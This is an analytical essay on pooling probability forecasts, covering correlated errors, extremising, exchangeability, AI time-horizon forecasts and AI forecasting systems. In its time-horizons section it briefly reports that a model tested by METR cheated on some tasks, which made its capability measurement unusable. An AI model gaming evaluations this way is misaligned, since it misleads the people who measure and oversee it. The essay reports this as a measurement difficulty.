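If the errors of 169 people are uncorrelated, the error variance of their average forecast is 1/169 of one person's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is just over half, so 169 people do about as well as two people whose errors are uncorrelated. Pooling can therefore improve accuracy by a full standard deviation over many questions and still leave forecasts of AI far too low, because it averages out the errors peculiar to each person but not the ones they share.

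Changing the weights can't help much either. A linear pool always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so no weighting of the superforecasters' 9.7% and the experts' 24.6% gives more than 24.6%. To reach 50%, the experts would need a weight of 270% and the superforecasters a weight of minus 170%. The logarithmic pool and the median also stay within that range.

Extremising moves a forecast outside the range, but here it moves it in the wrong direction, because both averages are below 50% and extremising lowers them further. The table uses an exponent of 2, which squares the odds.

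| | Before extremising | After extremising | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' average | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Experts' average | 24.6% | 9.6% | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 17.2% | 4.1% | 0.69 | 0.92 |

If the event had not happened, extremising the linear pool would have lowered its Brier score from 0.029 to 0.002, a much smaller change. Extremising would have improved the expected score only if the true chance of the event was below about 10.6%, halfway between the pool's forecast of 17.2% and the extremised forecast of 4.1%. An exponent below 1 would have raised the forecast, but never past 50%.

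One rule from the previous section, multiplying the two groups' odds and dividing by the prior odds, could have given a higher forecast. With a shared prior of 3.4%, it gives 50%, but it assumes that the groups had entirely separate evidence. The participants had spent four months exchanging arguments, so their evidence can hardly have been separate. An analyst in 2022 would have had no good reason to choose this rule unless they already suspected that everyone was too cautious.

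### Time horizons in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described earlier, provides a newer test. In spring 2026 it forecast 80% time horizons, which METR estimates using software tasks and the time each one takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually completes them several times faster than a person.

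When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach by 31 December. The table compares the panel's medians with the horizons that would result if 1.5 hours grew at various rates until then.

| Forecast | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3.0 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
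| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 5.5 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| Growing tenfold in a year | 7.5 hours |

METR's old estimate of the doubling time was seven months, so the experts' median matches an extension of that trend, though the panellists may have reached their forecasts in some other way. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, an update in January 2026 put recent growth at about ten times a year.

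On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As the Forecasting Research Institute noted, this was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Measured in doublings, the record had risen by almost nine tenths of the amount that the median expert expected by December.

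Later models have been harder to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its collection take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

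Even the figure for Mythos depends on how METR times the people who attempt its tasks. METR averages the times of successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the same correction applies to Mythos's 80% horizon, that horizon was already between 4.0 and 4.6 hours in May, above all three medians. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the growth rate would be easier to score fairly than a forecast of the number of hours.

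Indirect evidence about models released since then suggests that the panel's medians were too low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converts scores on a general index of AI capability into 80% time horizons and gets roughly six hours for Google's systems and nine for OpenAI's by the autumn, around twice the panel's medians. These are estimates rather than METR's own measurements, so they can't settle the panel's question.

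Naam's main argument is that these benchmark figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On real work, systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Someone who forecast METR's measure too low could therefore still have overestimated AI's usefulness at work. But the gap between benchmark and workplace performance doesn't count against a forecast of METR's measure, because such a forecast doesn't predict performance on real work.

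### Who was too optimistic?

Forecasts over the past two years have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average. In the February analysis, giving equal weight to each prediction, rather than to each category of predictions, produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

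Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

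Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. That makes Greenblatt's forecast look too low, but METR's range for the overall acceleration is about 1.3 to 3 times, and Naam cites two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

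A pooled forecast can also be right about one aspect of AI and wrong about another. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. People therefore don't always underestimate benchmark progress, and raising every forecast to correct for the errors of 2022 would have made the benchmark forecast worse.

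Some predictions can't be scored in this way because they were made without probabilities. The State of AI Report counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions it made between 2018 and 2024. Its editors point out that most were of unlikely events, so a hit rate of about half could be impressive, but nobody can tell whether the forecasts were calibrated.

### People, trends, or both?

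In the tournament, the pooled forecast did no better than continuing the trend, but somebody still has to choose the trend. In April 2026, the data gave some support to both a doubling time of seven months and a growth rate of ten times a year, which led to forecasts of 3.4 and 7.5 hours respectively. *METR Time Horizons* reported the faster rate but predicted that it wouldn't last, because part of it came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Growth would probably slow once reinforcement learning made up a large share of their computing budgets, in 2026 or 2027. Predicting this slowdown took human judgment, because a curve fitted to past results could not have shown when the trend would change.

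The AI Futures Project combines trends with judgment to forecast when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, after seeing METR's new data, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that a model would need from three years of work to one, because a new model impressed him. This moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

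By a rough calculation, a model starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026 needs just over nine doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes four months, this takes about 37 months. If the first takes four months and each later one is a tenth shorter than the one before, it takes about 25. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add about six months on the first curve and two on the second, so the choice of curve matters more here than tripling the target. The data so far can't rule out either curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this among the huge weaknesses of their earlier method, and have added two other trends, in companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up their programmers.

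Combining people's forecasts with trends is most useful when the two err in opposite directions. If the panel predicts 3.4 hours, the fast trend gives 7.5 and the truth is 5, the geometric mean of the two forecasts, 5.05, is much closer than either. If the truth is 9, the mean is closer than the panel's forecast but further off than the trend. Combining groups of people can help in the same way. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters predicted slower progress than occurred and company leaders predicted slightly faster progress, so pooling their forecasts would have cancelled some of the error. But the panel would have had to include company leaders in early 2025, when many people thought they were exaggerating to attract investors.

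For measures like the time horizon, it seems sensible to start from the recent trend and ask people mainly why it might speed up or slow down, but the evidence for this approach is still thin. The tournament compared people's forecasts with trends across many subjects, while METR's measure offers only one unfinished comparison, whose outcome could depend on how METR scores cheating. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

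### How many tests have there been?

The tournament's four AI results are related, since better models tend to do better on every test. Suppose one superforecaster had given all four of her group's probabilities. If she considered the results unrelated, she would have given all four together a chance of about one in 32,000, and seeing them all happen would be very strong evidence against her view of AI. If she instead thought that any AI able to win olympiad gold would also achieve the other three results, she could be individually coherent and give all four together a 2.3% chance, the lowest of her four probabilities. That would still be a bad miss, but a calibrated forecaster will occasionally have one like it.

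Correlation among the results also narrows the difference between the groups. If the results were unrelated, the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If gold implied the rest, the ratio would be only 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7. The formula for correlated errors gives a similar answer when we apply it to questions instead of people. Four questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 questions with unrelated errors.

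Newer results add less evidence than their number suggests, for the same reason. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records the panel's forecasts, made in August and September 2025, of whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Anyone who failed to predict the olympiad result because they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would probably have failed to predict this proof too. Time horizons, benchmark scores and the speed of AI research also depend largely on how fast models improve.

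Agreement between methods should be discounted in the same way. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and take this as a stronger signal than any one of them alone. It is somewhat stronger, but the people who answer surveys and trade in markets have seen the same benchmark results and often the same forecasting models, so an error in those could affect all three.

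The expert panel's monthly surveys will provide many more resolved forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to be precise enough to score. The questions on which forecasters disagree strongly will be the most useful. For example, the panel's median forecasts for 2030 were low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems.

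Another set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would barely help to decide between the two groups, because it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe

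The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' figure. They had also given AI progress too little probability, but the individual scores don't support concluding that they underestimated the extinction risk as well.

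This is a reason not to weight forecasts of extinction by the short-term scores, but it is weak evidence that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. The scores cover all 38 questions, many of which have nothing to do with AI. With so few questions, a person's score also depends a good deal on luck, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Even a strong correlation would not show that people who are good at forecasting test scores two years ahead are also good at forecasting extinction decades ahead.

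## Where do exchangeability assumptions fail?

Short-term accuracy can help us judge forecasts of extinction only if short-term questions and extinction questions are alike in the ways that matter. Pooling often depends on such judgments. Averaging forecasts with equal weights means treating the forecasters as interchangeable, and applying an extremising exponent fitted to old questions means treating the new questions as like the old ones. Exchangeability formalises this judgment. Events are exchangeable for a forecaster if reordering them would not change any of her probabilities.

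Exchangeability is a property of one person's probabilities, so a forecaster who assumes it needs only to be individually coherent. Joint coherence matters when we ask how a whole panel's forecasts can vary.

### Urns and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and Ruth draws balls without putting them back. The probability of red then blue is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%, and the probability of blue then red is 2/5 × 3/4, which is also 30%. Reordering a longer sequence doesn't change its probability either, so the draws are exchangeable. But they aren't independent, because drawing a red ball first makes red less likely on the second draw. The table compares this urn with two others.

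| Urn | Second ball is red | Second is red, if the first was | Exchangeable? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three red, two blue, balls not put back | 60% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Three red, two blue, balls put back | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Either 90% or 10% red, equally likely, balls put back | 50% | 82% | Yes | No |

Draws from the last urn are independent if we know its contents. We don't know them, so a red ball is evidence that the urn is mostly red.

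De Finetti proved in 1937 that if someone considers an unlimited sequence of yes-or-no events exchangeable, their probabilities are the same as if every event were an independent draw with one common but unknown chance. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) explain in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that this chance is the long-run share of events that happen, and that the person's probabilities for the sequence determine exactly how likely they think each possible share is.

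De Finetti's theorem explains why we can learn from frequencies. Suppose Ruth and Tom both consider a long series of drugs exchangeable. Tom starts as if he had seen ten drugs and one had been approved, and Ruth as if nine of ten had been. Each then adds the new results to this imaginary record and uses the combined approval rate as a forecast.

| Drugs seen | Approved | Tom's next forecast | Ruth's next forecast |
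|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 35% | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 59.5% | 60.3% |

Their priors differ, but the gap shrinks from 80 points to less than one. Shared evidence doesn't guarantee this in general, but it does here because both forecasters consider the drugs exchangeable and neither has ruled out any range of approval rates.

De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008) argue in *Exchangeable Lower Previsions* that an assumption of exchangeability is justified by evidence that similar processes produce the events. They distinguish this "evidence of symmetry" from "symmetry of evidence", which is merely having no information that would tell the events apart. A person who gives a single exact probability for everything has to treat the two cases the same way. De Cooman and colleagues therefore let people state a buying price for each bet and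 a selling price that may be higher, which can distinguish the two cases. They call such prices "coherent" when they are consistent with one another, which extends individual coherence to ranges. Many uses of exchangeability in forecasting seem to rest on symmetry of evidence alone.

### Forecasters who share their errors

Equal weights make sense if the forecasters are exchangeable, meaning that it wouldn't matter which forecaster gave which forecast. But exchangeable forecasters needn't be independent. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The earlier formula for the variance of the average error then follows in three steps.

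1. The variance of the sum of the errors includes each forecaster's own variance, which contributes n × v.
2. It also includes a covariance of r × v for each ordered pair, which contributes n(n − 1) × r × v.
3. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average, v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If m forecasters had independent errors, the variance of their average would be v/m. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

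n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

As a panel grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasters approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between forecasters, so at r = 0.5 even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

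Neither averaging forecasts nor taking their median removes the error they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a study of AI systems whose errors overlap heavily, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out that shared error passes unchanged through any rule whose result rises by one unit when every forecast does. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all such rules. Correcting shared error takes information from outside the forecasts, such as the answers to earlier questions.

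The same number also determines how far to extremise. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, studies n exchangeable forecasters whose log odds follow a bell curve, with correlation r once the outcome is known. If they are calibrated and the prior is 50%, the correct combined log odds are their average log odds multiplied by n / (1 + (n − 1)r), so this number is the extremising exponent. Forecasts of 70% and 80% combine to 90% if r is 0, to 82% if r is 0.5 and to 76% if r is 0.95.

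So far, every pair of forecasters has had the same error correlation. The panel isn't exchangeable when some forecasters share sources, training or a school of thought and others don't. Suppose ten forecasters are equally accurate, but nine belong to one school and have errors with a correlation of 0.9, while the tenth is an outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs. Equal weights give the outsider 10%, and the average has 75% of a single forecaster's error variance. The best weight for the outsider is 48%, which lowers the variance to 48% of a single forecaster's.

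Equal weights also make the pooled forecast depend on how many people the organiser recruits from each group. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the sceptics' final median for existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If everyone had given their group's median, the linear pool of the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants would have been 10.1%. With 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, it would have been 1.9%, even without new evidence about AI.

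It is often hard to tell how much a shared source matters. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. They might all have used the same column, or each might have used a different one. A client who knows only that they shared a dataset can't tell how many separate pieces of evidence she is hearing.

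The best defence of equal weights is that the alternatives need so much data. The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament form 14,196 pairs, and 38 resolved questions are too few to estimate a correlation for each pair. Kahn's simulations also suggest that averaging does little harm when correlations are high. With ten simulated experts, a simple average did much worse than Kahn's full model at low correlations, but about as well at a correlation of 0.5. A rule that assumed independence did well when there was no correlation, but deteriorated sharply as the correlation and the number of experts grew.

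### From political questions to AI

Weights and extremising exponents have to come from questions that have already resolved, and many of these are about short-run politics. Baron and colleagues' exponents for medians, 1.78 for the more expert forecasters and 2.34 for the less expert, came from questions about international events. If an analyst applies them to the AI experts' 2022 median forecast of a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the first exponent lowers the forecast to 0.2% and the second to 0.03%.

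An analyst needs at least two settings, the point from which to move the forecast and how far to move it. She can legitimately carry fitted settings over between political and AI questions only if she considers the two kinds exchangeable, meaning that swapping an AI question, with its forecasts and its outcome, for a political one would change none of her probabilities. Satopää and Ungar expect fitted settings to carry over between similar problems because the forecasters' weights and their combined underconfidence are likely to stay the same.

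Both are likely to differ for AI. The starting point should be the prior. Past governments give a reasonable prior for whether a prime minister will leave office within a year, but we have no record of cases similar to extinction caused by AI. If the right prior is below 3%, the experts' forecast should move up, but both borrowed exponents move it down.

The right distance depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In Kahn's model, the best exponent for a very large calibrated panel is 1/r, so an exponent of 1.78 corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. If people who forecast AI read the same benchmark results and the same few scenarios, their correlation might be 0.8. The exponent should then be 1.25, which would turn 3% into 1.3% rather than 0.2%. (This still assumes a prior of 50%, which is hard to defend for extinction.)

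No single extremising exponent suits every question, even when the questions are exchangeable. In the model of *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the ideal amount of extremising varies across questions according to a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. A fitted exponent is a compromise over many questions, and an analyst who applies it to one unprecedented event gets none of the benefit of averaging.

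The most direct way to test whether the settings transfer is to fit them on every topic but one and then score them on the topic left out. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) does this for rules that combine human and AI forecasts. On the ForecastBench question set, a rule fitted to other topics did better on questions about prices than one fitted to price questions, perhaps because it had more data. But in a set of social-science experiments, a rule fitted to other topics did much worse on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims. The paper concludes that such changes are hard to anticipate, so the analyst has to run the test on AI questions specifically.

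That takes more outcomes than the field has. An exponent of 1.78 turns a pooled forecast of 80% into 92%. To tell whether such events happen 80% or 92% of the time, the analyst needs about 40 unrelated questions for the difference to be twice the standard error. The tournament's four AI results may be so closely related that they carry little more information than one. If enough AI questions resolve and the exponent that fits political questions also fits them, it would be reasonable to use it on further questions about benchmarks or revenue. Using it on extinction questions would need a separate argument. Nobody can test that use on outcomes, so the argument would have to rest on reasons to think that the forecasters' errors have the same causes on both kinds of question.

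### When the order carries information

Suppose a company releases ten AI models in sequence, and five of them pass a certain test. Someone who considers the releases exchangeable, and who initially thought every pass rate equally likely, will give the next model a 50% chance of passing, whatever order the results came in. If the first five failed and the last five passed, that forecast seems too low, because the order of the results shows that the models have been getting better.

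The order of the results can be used to check exchangeability. Five passes and five failures can come in 252 orders, and a forecaster who considers the releases exchangeable must think these orders equally likely. The chance that all the failures come first is therefore 1 in 252. Seeing that order is strong evidence against exchangeability if the analyst decided beforehand to look for improvement. It is weaker evidence if she was looking for any striking pattern, because many of the 252 orders would have struck her.

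A forecaster can apply the assumption to growth instead of results, which works as long as the trend holds. METR's time horizons are plainly not exchangeable, since later ones are longer, but the times they take to double might be. Suppose the last eight doublings took 7, 7, 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 4 months. If these times are exchangeable, their order is irrelevant, and the forecaster might use the average of 5.5 months, which implies growth of about 4.5 times in a year. But under exchangeability, the chance of all four slow doublings coming first is 1 in 70. If something changed after the fourth doubling, she should use 4 months, which implies growth of eight times in a year.

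The forecaster who accepts the break has only four doublings to learn from. If the speed-up was temporary, the four earlier doublings may predict next year better.

Forecasters' errors can change over time, as they did on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, so past errors aren't always exchangeable with future ones.

### Finite and unlimited panels

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences that could continue forever, but a panel of forecasters can't. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Two draws without replacement are exchangeable and always differ in color. Adding a third exchangeable draw would require every two draws to differ, which is impossible with only two colors. De Cooman and colleagues show that any finite exchangeable collection is equivalent to drawing every ball, without replacement, from an urn of unknown contents. An interpretation as independent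 draws with a common chance is guaranteed only for sequences that could continue forever.

In the formula for correlated errors, 1 + (n − 1)r can't be negative because a variance can't be, so r must be at least −1/(n − 1). The correlation can therefore be as low as −1 for two forecasters and −0.1 for eleven, but it can't be negative in an unlimited exchangeable panel.

The earlier panel of eleven, whose lowest and highest forecasts are always 90 points apart, is at this limit. Its members are exchangeable because chance assigns their roles. If the event happens, one randomly chosen member has forecast 10%, another 100% and the other nine 90%. The total of the forecasts is fixed once we know the outcome, so any two forecasts then have a correlation of exactly −0.1.

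A panel of eleven exchangeable forecasters, exactly one of whom was misled, can't be extended to twelve exchangeable members. Any eleven of the twelve would have to include exactly one who was misled. But if one of the twelve was misled, the other eleven include nobody who was, and if two were misled, some groups of eleven include both.

Suppose instead that we recruit eleven people at random from a very large population whose members have the same individual records as the panel's. When the event happens, one in eleven of the population says 10%, one in eleven says 100% and the rest say 90%. When it doesn't, one in eleven says 90%, one in eleven says 0% and the rest say 10%. Everyone is still calibrated, but given the outcome, the recruits' forecasts are now practically independent. Some panels will therefore include nobody who was misled, or nobody who knows the answer, and the chance of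 a 90-point gap falls from 100% to 41%.

In *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and Babichenko (2022) determine which patterns of forecasts are jointly coherent when we know only how many people gave each forecast. In their main example, the prior is 50% and everyone says either 25% or 75%. Because the forecasters are calibrated, on average three quarters of them must say 75% if the event happens, and one quarter if it doesn't. They prove that any pattern is jointly coherent if it can be split into one part for each outcome with these averages. To produce such a pattern, someone who knows the outcome chooses how many people should get a signal that leads them to say 75%, then picks that many at random, which is again a draw without replacement.

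With nine forecasters, for instance, the number who say 75% could be uniformly distributed from 0 to 9, but not from 1 to 8. In the second case, even if the event fails to happen only when the number is 1 to 4, an average of 2.5 of the nine forecasters, or 27.8%, say 75% when it doesn't happen, which is above the required 25%.

Counting forecasts without recording who made them can hide a failure of joint coherence. Suppose Ruth and Uma always agree and Tom always says the opposite. Half the time they say 33% and he says 67%, and the other half the numbers are swapped. This is impossible under a shared prior, for the same reason that Ruth and Tom's mirrored pattern is. But an anonymous survey would show only that two people said 33% and one said 67% half the time, and the reverse the other half. Those counts are jointly coherent, since a different person could have been the odd one out each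 time.

Arieli and Babichenko also quantify the earlier result that independent forecasts become jointly incoherent once a panel is large enough. Suppose the prior is 50% and each forecaster is equally likely to be above or below it by a fixed amount.

| Forecasters | Most extreme forecasts that are jointly coherent |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 25% and 75% |
| 10 or 11 | 37.7% and 62.3% |
| 100 or 101 | 46.0% and 54.0% |

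When the forecasts needn't be independent, they can stay far apart in a panel of any size, but their variance around the panel's mean can't exceed p(1 − p)/4 on average, where p is the prior. At a prior of 50%, this limit is 0.0625, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A panel with an even number of forecasters reaches the limit when half are told the outcome and the rest are told nothing. Because this limit doesn't rise as the panel grows, the variance is a better check for a shared prior than the distance between the lowest and highest forecasts.

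### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is partial exchangeability, in which the analyst sorts the items into groups and treats only the members of each group as exchangeable. AI questions would then have one exponent and political questions another. But each group would have less data, and the AI group might have almost none.

A hierarchical model uses data from all the groups to estimate the exponent for each one. It treats the topics as exchangeable, with each topic's exponent drawn from a common distribution. Suppose the best exponent averages 2 across many topics, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a handful of AI questions give an estimate of 0.4, with a standard error of 1. The model weights the AI estimate by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 20%, which gives an exponent of 1.68. Once enough AI questions have resolved to bring the standard error down to 0.25, the weight rises to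 80% and, if the AI estimate is still 0.4, the exponent falls to 0.72. The analyst would then move AI forecasts towards 50% instead of away from it.

While data on AI are scarce, the hierarchical model's estimate for AI depends mostly on the other topics. This helps if AI is similar to them. If AI is unlike all of them, the model moves AI's exponent in the wrong direction and understates the uncertainty about it. The model still assumes exchangeability, but among topics instead of questions.

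The matching repair for forecasters is to group people by source or school, average within each group, and then average the groups. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that, other things being equal, the error tends to fall as the number of groups rises. In the example of nine members of one school and an outsider, giving each group half the weight reduces the error variance from 75% of one person's to 48%, which is almost exactly the minimum possible. But if the analyst is wrong about the school and all ten people's errors are unrelated, the same weights give a variance of 28%, compared with 10% for a plain average. Grouping also lets a school gain weight by presenting itself as two.

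An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing the groups by asking forecasters to predict each other's reports, as Frongillo and colleagues propose. If all forecasters share one signal, each also has one private signal, and the answer is the sum of all the signals, one such question is enough for any number of forecasters. But the method fails if several forecasters unknowingly share a mistaken assumption.

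### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Even when a process is known to be exchangeable, a forecaster who knows nothing else about it can pass a test of his knowledge. Sandroni and Shmaya consider Alice, who wants to test whether Bob knows the process behind a series of events. Both know that the process is exchangeable, and Bob's forecasts must be consistent with some exchangeable process. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that if Alice's test uses a finite number of events and gives a fully informed forecaster at least a 95% chance of passing, an ignorant Bob can choose his forecasts at random in a way that gives him practically the same chance, whatever the true process is.

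The proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing one, but one is easy to find for a weak test. Suppose Alice requires Bob's average forecast over 1,000 events to be within five percentage points of the share that happen. Bob can start at 50% and then forecast roughly the share seen so far. He will almost certainly pass, because he learns the frequency along the way.

Exchangeability does make a difference when the series of events is unlimited. Alice can then learn the true common chance from the long-run frequency, and she can learn from Bob's forecasts exactly how likely he thought each possible chance was at the start. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that compares the two. An informed forecaster is certain to pass it, and no strategy lets an ignorant one pass it reliably. Exchangeability and unlimited data are both necessary. Without exchangeability, Bob can pass even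 a test with unlimited data. Surprisingly, no finite amount of data is enough, even though Alice can estimate the common chance as precisely as she likes.

Comparing Bob's Brier score with that of someone who only follows past frequencies is more practical, but we learn little from it if the events really are exchangeable. If the true chance is 50%, someone who knows this from the start beats the frequency-follower by only about 0.001 per event over 1,000 events. Ruth beat the frequency-follower by 0.16 per drug on her 200 drugs, because the trial summaries let her distinguish drugs that the frequency-follower had to treat as exchangeable.

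## Does pooling the forecasts of AI systems work?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Their forecasts are also much easier to pool than people's, because an analyst can run one system a hundred times or ask dozens of different systems the same question. How much pooling helps depends on why the forecasts differ.

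### How accurate are the systems?

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions concern data series such as share prices, and "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

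"Indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would still fall at least this far behind by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 14–16%, so they may well be slightly worse. The institute also has to extrapolate to newer questions, because it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024.

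In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants on the forecasting site Metaculus. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes this as the first time an AI had won. People did better in Metaculus's own comparison that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems. That difference is far too small to be significant, but people also took the top four places on a leaderboard of individuals.

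The tests differ partly because their human participants differ. Metaculus picks its professionals for their past accuracy, while anyone can enter the Cup, and few human entrants have time to research every question as thoroughly as a bot can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says recent tournament successes are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

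Forecasters also have access to different information in different tests. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but many ForecastBench market questions have a public price that a system can repeat. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound, because we can't tell from a good score on market questions whether a system has added any information beyond the price.

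Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts still think they are weaker than top superforecasters.

### When one model disagrees with itself

Suppose an analyst asks one language model the same question ten times. Every run uses the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), but the runs differ in the articles they retrieve and in the random sampling that chooses each word. The runs resemble ten forecasters with a shared prior and different private information. If they were exactly that, they would be jointly coherent, and any two could be 90 points apart on at most 18.2% of questions.

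Because their outputs are sampled at random, runs of the same AI system don't behave like coherent forecasters who share a prior. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and each run reports either 60% or 80% at random. Two runs that have read the same articles can then differ by 20 points, whereas coherent forecasters with the same prior and evidence would give the same probability. The runs are also miscalibrated, because only 70% of the events they rate at 80% will happen.

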